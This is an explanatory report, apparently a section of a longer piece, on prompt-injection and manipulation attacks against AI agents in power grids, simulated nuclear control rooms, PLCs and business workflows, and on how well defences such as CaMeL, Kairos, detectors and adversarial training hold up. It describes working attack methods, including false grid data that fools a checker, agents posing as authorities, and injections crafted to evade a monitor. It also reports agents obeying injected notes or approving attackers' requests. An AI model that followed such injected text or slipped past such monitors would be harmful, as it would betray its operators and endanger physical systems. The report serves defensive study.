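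Power grids use a more general version of this check. A program estimates the state of the grid, *x*, from the measurements, *z*. In a simplified linear model, the measurements should equal *Hx* apart from small errors, where *H* describes how the grid's physics connects the two. The program compares the measurements with its estimate, *x̂*, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large:

difference = *z* − *Hx̂*

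An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *Hc* to the measurements. The estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the difference becomes

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The difference does not change, so the check detects nothing. The attacker needs to know the grid model and control all the measurements that have to change. This is easier in local grids, which have few sensors to check a false reading against.

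### When the agent and its checker see the same false data

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested what such an attack does to a common design for grid agents, in which the agent proposes an action and a separate program simulates it before approving it. The simulated local grid had 26 solar installations. Each request was to let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage, and was unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere on the grid above 1.05 times its nominal value.

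For example, suppose the true voltage is 1.045 and the extra power would raise it by 0.015 to 1.060, which is unsafe. If false solar data lowers the estimated voltage to 1.030, the checker calculates 1.045 and approves the extra power. Its arithmetic is correct, but it uses the same false estimate as the agent.

The table shows how several checkers performed against an attacker who controlled all the data from the solar installations.

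| How the checker decides | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation and a test for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Same as the first, after reading the solar data again | 94% | 3% |
| Same as the first, plus four independent smart meters and a small trial change | 3% | 22% |

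The independent meters helped because the checker added the predicted rise directly to their readings. Under attack, this direct check let through 8% of unsafe requests. When the grid's estimation program blended the same readings with the false solar data, 32% got through. Both checks used settings meant to reject the same small share of safe requests. A company that buys independent sensors can therefore lose most of their benefit by averaging their readings with those from compromised sensors.

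The 3% result doesn't hold against an attacker who studies the new checker. In a later round, attackers got 87% of unsafe requests past it by making the solar installations appear to have almost no spare capacity, so that the simulation underestimated the voltage rise. After Xia blocked that method, attacks designed for the checker still succeeded 20% of the time. The checker probably rejects a smaller share of safe requests in ordinary use, because every request in the test was deliberately close to the limit.

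Xia then put three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) in charge of the decisions, with access to the smart meters but no compulsory check. They read the meters in 89% to 100% of episodes, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack broke the voltage limit. When the request included an injected note saying that verification was unnecessary, the models approved three of 87 unsafe requests. Haiku approved two without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places.

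Ordinary mistakes in the grid's records did more harm than the note. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong electrical phase, the agents' decisions broke the limit in five of 69 unsafe requests. The compulsory checker blocked all three approvals caused by the note but let one unsafe decision through when the records were wrong.

The agents were also cautious, releasing only 68% to 76% of the power that was safe to release. These results are encouraging for current models, but they come from one simulated grid and one family of models, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks.

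*TwinGridShield* (2026), another grid study, reports that 84.2% of proposed actions were unsafe, but a random generator produced those actions according to fixed settings. The figure therefore reflects the test's design and doesn't measure how often an attacker can hijack a language model.

### Talking a control room into an accident

In *NRT-Bench* (2026), Lee, Choi and colleagues attacked a team of five agents running a simulated nuclear power plant. The agents had different roles, such as senior operator and safety adviser, and all ran on the same model. The attackers could send up to ten messages per session, posing as people such as regulators, managers or equipment suppliers. An attack succeeded if the simulator recorded the loss of one of six critical safety functions.

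The researchers first generated new attacks against two of the models, with about 570 sessions for each. They then replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models.

| Model running the team | New attacks | Replayed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Not tested | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate on replayed attacks but the higher of the two rates on new ones. Replaying the same messages makes the comparison between models fairer, but unlike the new attacks, replayed ones can't adapt to what the team has just done. The lower rates in the last column therefore probably understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

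Extra safeguards had mixed effects. Ten additional control layers reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 27.1% to 20.2%, but the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. With all ten layers active and the plant starting in a stable state, adding the safety adviser cut the rate for GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1%, and in the logs its adviser approved many requests from attackers who claimed authority. Each rate in the adviser comparison comes from 72 sessions, so the rise for Claude Haiku 4.5 could be due to chance, but the drop for GPT-5.4 mini is unlikely to be.

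At least one of the four models failed in 50 of the 149 replayed sessions, but there was no session in which all four failed. A plant that required all four to agree before acting would have stopped all of those attacks, though a real attacker could write messages to mislead several models at once.

Lee and colleagues describe their plant as an abstract text simulator, and they used a simple program in place of the human who approves important actions. The experiment is good evidence that attackers can manipulate teams of agents over several messages, but it can't show how often a real reactor, with trained staff and physical protection systems, would reach a dangerous state.

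### From access to physical damage

Access to a programmable logic controller (PLC) does not guarantee the ability to cause damage. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents network access to four commercial PLCs, each controlling a simulated physical process, and instructed the agents to cause a harmful condition and keep it going. The agents did not know which protocol the PLC used or which stored values affected the process.

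They succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, or 31.3%, with at least one success on every combination of PLC and process. In 98 runs, the agent never read valid data from the PLC. In another 62, it changed a value that affected the process but couldn't sustain the harm, for example because the PLC's own logic can overwrite a change. Among runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, it succeeded in 44.2% when it had a limited view of the process and 64.0% when it had a fuller one.

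These were attackers' own agents, so the results don't measure prompt injection, but they suggest what a hijacked agent could do with similar access. A company's maintenance agent might be more dangerous than the agents in the test because it may already have the right connection settings, a list of which values control what, and live plant readings.

The best-known demonstration of a hijacked assistant causing physical effects is the calendar-invitation attack described earlier, which Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair carried out in a home in 2025 against Google's assistant Gemini. After the user sent an ordinary reply such as "thanks", Gemini switched off lights, opened shutters and turned on a boiler. Waiting for that reply helped the attack get around safeguards against acting directly on outside text. Google added further protections after the researchers reported the attack.

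Gemini had direct control of those devices, so the attack didn't need an engineer to approve a work order. Large buildings may soon face similar risks. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models in heating, ventilation and cooling, found that tools for building management had become available faster than evidence-based guidance on deploying them.

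### Has a hijacked agent caused physical harm?

Some accounts of industrial AI make attacks sound more common than the evidence supports. Chigullapally and colleagues mix experiments, real incidents and invented examples, and describe some of the invented ones in the past tense.

| Example in the review | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| A language model suggests an unsafe pressure at an oil refinery | Illustration, with no refinery named |
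| A contractor plants a backdoor in a power company's model, and an audit later finds it | Reads like a real case, but has no company, date or source |
| Poisoned maintenance logs make an aerospace company's model play down overheating | Refers to research on poisoning, but identifies no actual incident |
| Prompt injection works on 31 of 36 applications | Experiment on general applications, not industrial ones |
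| A robot in a European car plant nearly causes an accident after misjudging where a worker's hands are | Reported near miss caused by poor lighting and reflections, with no attacker |
| Stuxnet destroys centrifuges used to enrich uranium | Real attack through conventional malware, with no AI agent |

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker hijacking an AI agent and causing injury or physical damage at a power plant, water company or factory. The smart-home attack had physical effects, but researchers carried it out as a test.

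This absence is only modestly reassuring. The agencies' guidance places language models mainly on business networks, so few may yet have had the access needed to do physical damage. A false work order would also be hard to trace. If the oven overheated, investigators would find that a technician had followed an approved order, and they might never examine the report the assistant had read.

### What the agencies advise

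The December 2025 guidance is voluntary. In its summary, the NSA (2025) tells operators to use AI in operational technology (OT) only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. Four parts of the guidance matter most for agents.

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Their concern is reliability, since a model can invent a plausible but false answer even when nobody has attacked it. In the oven example, the assistant could summarise a report about the safety system but should not decide when that system cuts the power.

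The plant should send the readings that an AI system needs to a separate network, without giving the system a permanent connection back into the plant. An attacker who hijacked the maintenance assistant could make it misread or leak the data but couldn't use it to send commands to the PLC. This separation would not stop a false work order, because a person would carry the order into the plant.

Operators should require human approval and limit active control by AI when no person is involved, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. Approval adds little protection if the engineer sees only the assistant's summary of the report. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. For example, an engineer who checked the oven with a handheld thermometer would find that the contractor's sensor was accurate.

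If an AI system fails or gives results outside safe bounds, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it stops working, so a manual procedure that nobody has practised for years may be a poor fallback.

The guidance also says operators should find out from equipment suppliers which products contain AI, whether those products can work without a constant internet connection, and how to switch the AI features off.

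### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

From then on, the provider must manage the system's risks, make human oversight possible, build in automatic logging and protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning. The company that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt.

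The term "safety component" leaves out many of the agents that an attacker could misuse. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main would probably count, but an office assistant that drafts the water company's work orders probably would not. A false work order could still lead a technician to damage the same main. Systems on the market before the deadline are also mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. That exemption could last a long time in an industry that keeps equipment for decades.

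Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, fills part of this gap. It requires larger energy and water companies, among others, to manage the security of all the computer systems they rely on, including those from outside suppliers. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, whether it began in a PLC or in an assistant on the business network.

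## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can make hijacking rarer or make a hijacked agent less dangerous, but most methods also stop the agent from completing some of the user's own tasks. A test of a defence therefore needs to measure at least the attack success rate and the share of those tasks that the agent still completes. The table compares four kinds of defence for a running agent.

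| Defence | How it works | Typical cost | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance training | The model learns to ignore planted instructions | The agent may abandon tasks that look suspicious | New kinds of attack, false facts |
| Detectors | A separate program screens what the agent reads | Useful content disappears with the attack | Attacks that read like ordinary business |
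| Restricted influence | Fixed rules limit what outside data can change | The agent can't choose new steps after reading | False values inside permitted actions |
| Access limits and approval | Outside controls block or hold risky actions | Blocked first-time payees, staff time | Harm within the limits, approvals based on forged facts |

### Training the model to resist

Many developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's rules first, the user's requests second, and text from tools and documents last. They reward the model for following the higher-ranked text in many examples where a lower-ranked text contradicts it. The purchasing agent would learn to treat a request in a supplier's email as information about what the supplier wants. Like any learned separation, the ranking may fail on unfamiliar wording.

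OpenAI trained such a hierarchy into GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights anyone can download. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model against an attack program that could rewrite its injection up to 248 times per task. The program hijacked the model in 37 of 40 tasks, a higher rate than for either of the other two models tested this way.

Adversarial training adds injections that have worked against a model to its training data, and teaches it to finish the user's task despite them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection of injections produces a stronger defence, using two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4% of the tasks and collected 4,282 working injections, while PISmith succeeded on 68.8% and collected 7,132.

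The researchers then trained two small models on each collection, using either supervised fine-tuning on recorded good behaviour or reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of 40 new tasks the worst of three unfamiliar attacks hijacked. Its last column covers a third collection, gathered with the researchers' own method, PIPETTE.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
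| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four settings, but in two of these the difference was only one or two tasks. The 40 tasks were also unusually easy to attack. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are good evidence that training on more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they only weakly suggest that it makes the defence worse.

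He and colleagues suspect that the attack programs had become repetitive. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more reward by rewording the trick than by looking for another. PIPETTE therefore has a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, and condenses the descriptions into a list of distinct strategies. It then adds a reward for new ones:

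novelty reward = success × (1 − coverage)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. Coverage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully the strategies already on the list explain the attack, so a reworded old attack gets almost no credit. PIPETTE's collection was the most varied by this measure, but it was also the largest, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of size. The researchers also haven't checked the coverage scores against human judgement.

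Training can also make an agent too timid to be useful. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40.2% to 15.5%, with no attack present. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but it gave one reward for the whole task:

reward = (user's task done) × (1 − attacker's task done)

An agent that gives up receives zero, exactly like an agent that obeys the attacker, and nothing tells it which step went wrong. PIPETTE adds a score for each token the agent writes:

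score = ln(P(token, if told to ignore the injection) ÷ P(token, if told to obey it))

A positive score marks a token as more typical of safe behaviour, so the model gets feedback on every part of its answer. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. With both additions, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before any training.

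After PIPETTE training, the rewriting program hijacked GPT-OSS-20B in four of 40 tasks, down from 37. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, its successes fell from 28 to two, but the agent also finished fewer of the user's tasks under attack (90.0%, down from 97.5%). The program ran on a small model and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so a better attacker would probably do more damage, as Google's swarm did when it ran on a stronger model. Resisting injected instructions also does little to protect an agent from false facts, which misled GPT-5.2 about half the time in the agent data injection tests.

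### Screening what the agent reads

Detectors such as PIGuard and Meta's PromptGuard screen incoming text for signs of an attack, as did the classifier that missed the EchoLeak email. The manufacturer could put a detector in front of the purchasing agent without changing the agent's model.

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the data. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON raises an alarm, because the data rather than the user must have prompted the call.

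He and colleagues compared these detectors with their own method on Qwen3-4B. The first two columns of results show averages across five ready-made attacks from AgentDojo and other studies.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
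| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

PromptGuard did not reduce the agent's task completion when there was no attack. Under attack, the agent completed far fewer tasks with PromptGuard than without it, because PromptGuard discards the whole document it flags, including the parts the agent needs. In the most extreme case, an attack that imitated the model's own formatting labels, PromptGuard stopped nearly every hijack, but the agent completed only 16.2% of the user's tasks, compared with 31.9% with no defence. An attacker could disrupt the purchasing agent by adding one suspicious line to a shared delivery schedule, so that PromptGuard discards the schedule.

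Other detectors also remove harmless text. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without any attack, a detector from the company Protect AI cut the share of ordinary tasks a GPT-4o agent completed from 85% to 40%.

A detector can also make no difference. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a very small banking test in which the agent made unauthorised transfers in four of six attacked runs, both with and without the PromptGuard detector. In the other two runs, the agent never read the injection, so every injection it read worked.

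### What happens when attackers adapt?

A defence that stops ready-made attacks may fail once an attacker studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the method they thought most likely to succeed, such as reinforcement learning or a genetic search in which a language model suggests changes of wording.

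| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the context with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
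| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The other four defences also failed, including two that aim to stop users from extracting harmful information. The attack on MELON shows how knowledge of a defence helps an attacker. The search program wrote an injection that told the agent to ignore the injection if it was only summarising a file. The second run therefore showed no sign of the attack, and MELON found no match.

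The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together found a successful attack in every scenario.

These attackers could use large amounts of computing power, and when they attacked a detector, they saw its confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues gave them these advantages to find out whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how often an average one would. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but warn that adding more of them doesn't solve the problem.

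Each of the 12 defences relies on a model to resist or recognise an attack, without fixed rules to limit what the model can do if deceived. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on resistance and detection alone, but it doesn't test designs that restrict actions.

Later papers more often include adaptive attacks, but the effort put into those attacks varies widely. He and colleagues' rewriting program hijacked a version of Meta-SecAlign in only 12.5% of tasks, compared with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues report. Much of the gap probably comes from the test, because the program ran on a small model and hijacked even the undefended version of the target model in only 17.5% of tasks. A buyer who sees a low rate should ask how well the same attacker did with the defence switched off.

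Nasr and colleagues also draw a lesson from image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks repeatedly failed. Models became meaningfully robust only when training generated new attacks against them as they changed. PIPETTE collects its attacks against the original model before training, so it doesn't yet fully apply that lesson.

### CaMeL: keeping outside text away from the plan

CaMeL is designed to limit what an attacker can achieve if a model is deceived. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had also worked on AgentDojo, published it in 2025. Its main parts are a planning model that never reads outside data, a reading model that has no tools, and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the plan (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

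Suppose the purchasing manager tells the agent to send a signed contract to a supplier's lawyer, whose address is in the supplier's latest email. An attacker has added hidden text to that email, telling the agent to send a rival's price quotes as well.

1. The planning model reads only the manager's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the lawyer's address, fetches the contract and sends the contract to the address.
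2. The interpreter fetches the email and keeps it away from the planning model.
3. The reading model looks through the email for the address. Even if it obeys the hidden text, it can't fetch or send the quotes, because it has no tools. All it can do is return a value, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label recording that it came from the supplier's email. The contract has a label too, which lists who may read it.
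5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a rule written in ordinary code checks the labels. It might allow confidential contracts to go only to people on an approved list.

The request for price quotes fails at step 3, because nothing in the email can add a line to the program. But the reading model would return a false address for the lawyer as it would any other address, so stopping this attack depends on the rule in step 5.

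That rule also causes much of the loss in usefulness. A rule that refuses every address from an outside email would block the lawyer's real address as well as the thief's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's rules halved the share of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

Other tests showed a smaller loss. With Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that the agent completed 57.7% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% with no defence. With Llama-3.1-8B, it completed slightly more with CaMeL (41.2%) than without it (40.2%). CaMeL let through fewer than 2% of the ready-made attacks with either model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

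Better planning won't help with tasks that can't be planned in advance. If the manager tells the agent to read a supplier's complaint and do whatever is necessary, the right next step depends on the complaint. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) found that agents using defences that set the plan in advance completed almost none of the work on open-ended tasks.

CaMeL also doesn't protect against false information inside a permitted action. It would not have stopped the doctored bearing datasheet in the earlier example, because the agent would have followed the right plan and used the right tool, but with the wrong temperature limit. A rule could block all figures from suppliers' documents, but then the agent couldn't do the job.

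### Successors to CaMeL

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before running any of it. One of its rules forbids the agent from sending money in any possible run if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. If the program could break the rule, a checker returns an example of how, and the planning model tries to repair the program. Checking first avoids wasting work on a plan that would fail at the last step. The checker considers some paths that could never happen, so it may reject safe programs.

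Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's labels can miss information that a program reveals by leaving data unchanged. In a simplified version of their example, a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich, and changes the note only if the account balance is low. CaMeL marks the note as secret only when it changes. If the balance is high, the note stays public and the program can email it out, revealing that the balance is high. An attacker who can't influence the planning model would struggle to get such a program written, so the practical danger is probably small.

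The researchers built an agent called Randori on a small programming language. They had used a proof checker to prove that the language's tracking was correct under stated assumptions. In the banking tests, Randori with its rules always on completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rules off. Attacks on Randori succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that included them.

The choice of rules can matter as much as the software that enforces them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two sets of rules on the same GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under rules based on where each piece of data came from, and 33.2% under the stricter information-flow rules of FIDES, an earlier system similar to CaMeL.

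AgentVisor, which Ying and colleagues designed, is a looser version of the same idea. The agent plans and reads as usual, but a second model reviews every tool call before it runs. This reviewer sees the agent's standing instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier calls. It doesn't see the emails or web pages, so text hidden in them can't address it directly. It makes three checks:

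- whether an agent with this role should use the tool at all
- whether the call serves the user's goal
- whether details such as the recipient match the user's request or the earlier record

If a check fails, the reviewer explains the problem and the agent tries once more. When the researchers replaced this retry with a simple block, the share of users' tasks completed under indirect attack fell from 66.7% to 13.3%.

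With AgentVisor, attacks reportedly succeeded 0.65% of the time on average, and the agent was 1.45% less useful than an undefended one. Ordinary tasks took about 1.4 times as long. But on a GPT-4o agent with no defence, six of the seven indirect attacks tested succeeded less than 4% of the time. The seventh is more informative, and AgentVisor reduced its success rate from 45.1% to 0.7%. All seven attacks used hand-written text, and the only adaptive test was small.

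The design has two other weak points. The agent's corrected call runs without a second review, so the reviewer won't catch a mistake in it. The reviewer is also a language model and can misjudge. If the manager says only "pay the new supplier's invoice", the reviewer has no account number from the manager to compare with the one on the invoice, so it would probably have to accept the invoice's number or block a genuine payment.

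### Limiting access

The simplest way to limit the damage is to give the agent less power. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends credentials that expire when a job ends, fresh permission checks for each request, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. It also suggests separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. The manufacturer could have one agent read suppliers' emails and another file payment requests, using a fixed form to pass information between them.

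Fixed limits can miss attacks and block legitimate tasks. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a list of approved payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The list reduced the attack success rate from 4.3% to 0.5%, but it also reduced the task completion rate from 86.6% to 79.7%. It checked only who would receive money, so it let an attacker change the account's password. It also blocked a user from paying rent to a new landlord. In that benchmark, the landlord has the same account number that the attacker uses in other tasks, so no list of accounts could allow the rent payment and also block payments to the attacker.

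*aiAuthZ* found a similar cost. Its payee list reduced ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment.

### Isolation that waits before deciding

Many actions look harmless until they turn out to be part of an attack. Hempel and colleagues designed Kairos for this problem. It runs the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, while a monitor outside checks every change to the user's files and every message to the internet. The agent can't avoid the monitor by writing its own script, because the script's file changes and messages must pass through the same checks.

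The company lists its trusted sources, its sensitive data and the places where that data may go. The monitor uses this list to allow or refuse actions in clear cases, and holds the rest. For example, an online guide may instruct a coding agent to install a small script that runs whenever the programmer saves a version of the code. Many genuine guides include such a step, so this step alone doesn't show whether the script is malicious. The monitor holds the change and lets the agent continue on a private copy of the files. If the script later tries to send out a secret key, the monitor blocks it, and the held change never reaches the real files. A language model or a person decides whether to allow held actions after seeing what followed.

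On AgentDojo, Kairos cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the 82.7% with no defence. With a strict version of Kairos that refused every uncertain action, the agent completed only 42.7%, and any improvement in stopping attacks was within the normal variation between runs.

The monitor has to decide at once on some actions, such as a web request whose answer the agent needs before it can continue. A payment request might be easier to hold, since the agent needs only a confirmation. The model that judges held actions also reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate its decisions. Hempel and colleagues also assume that a hijacked agent doesn't disguise stolen data, for example by encoding it. If it does, every action still has to pass the monitor, but the monitor may release the data without detecting it.

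### Human approval and the "Rule of Two"

In 2025, Meta proposed a "Rule of Two" for deciding when an agent needs supervision. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent should have no more than two of these in one session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers payments and deletions, so it applies to fraud and sabotage as well as data theft.

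The purchasing agent has all three properties, so under this rule a person would have to supervise it. Removing one property would not always make it safe. Without access to private data, it could still read a malicious web page and post something damaging in the company's name.

Supervision usually means that a person approves certain actions. The five-country guidance advises that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacked the agent could make it decide that no actions need approval. The guidance recommends requiring approval where a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, such as when resetting a system or deleting important records.

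Studies of computer security warnings have found that people pay less attention to a warning each time it reappears, and frequent approval requests from agents may well have the same effect. Even a diligent manager would need almost seven hours a day to check 200 payment requests from the purchasing agent at two minutes each. If only the ten largest require approval, the checks take 20 minutes, but a thief can avoid them by keeping each fraudulent payment small.

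Even a careful person may approve a harmful action if the request rests on forged facts, as with agent data injection. An approval screen is therefore more useful if it shows where the important details came from. It could show the manager that an account number is new and came from yesterday's email, instead of repeating the agent's assurance that the invoice matches the order. CaMeL's labels already record such origins to enforce rules, so they could also help the person who handles the exceptions.

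### Should companies use agents only for low-risk tasks?

The joint guidance comes from agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They advise starting small, widening an agent's access in stages, and withdrawing it after failures. Until security practices and tests mature, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a company might simplify the process or drop it instead.

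The success of the adaptive attacks is a good reason to follow this advice. If determined attackers can break most defences that rely on a model's judgement, a company should assume that someone will eventually hijack its agent. A hijacked agent that only sorts harmless enquiries can do little damage. Organisations without the staff to design rules like CaMeL's or run a monitor like Kairos can also apply the advice easily.

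Still, the advice to limit agents to low-risk work arguably gives up too much. Read literally, it rules out much of the work companies want agents to do, including that of the purchasing agent, which handles confidential contracts and requests payments. The guidance also explains how to require human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The Kairos results suggest that blanket refusal can be a poor choice too, because the strict version lost half of the agent's usefulness and stopped no more attacks than the version that waited.

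The most that a hijack can cost is a better guide to whether an agent is worth running than the type of task it does. In the earlier calculation, an agent that pays invoices and reads 50 items a day had an expected loss of $25 a day if one hijack could cost at most $5,000, and $500 a day if it could cost up to $100,000. If the agent saves the manufacturer $200 a day in staff time, it is worth running with the lower limit but not with the higher one.

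This argument works only where the company can enforce a limit from outside the agent and has some idea how often attacks succeed. It can limit payments this way, but it can only guess at the attack success rate. No setting caps the loss when an agent has access to confidential contracts or to equipment that could injure someone, so the agencies' caution is easier to justify in those cases.
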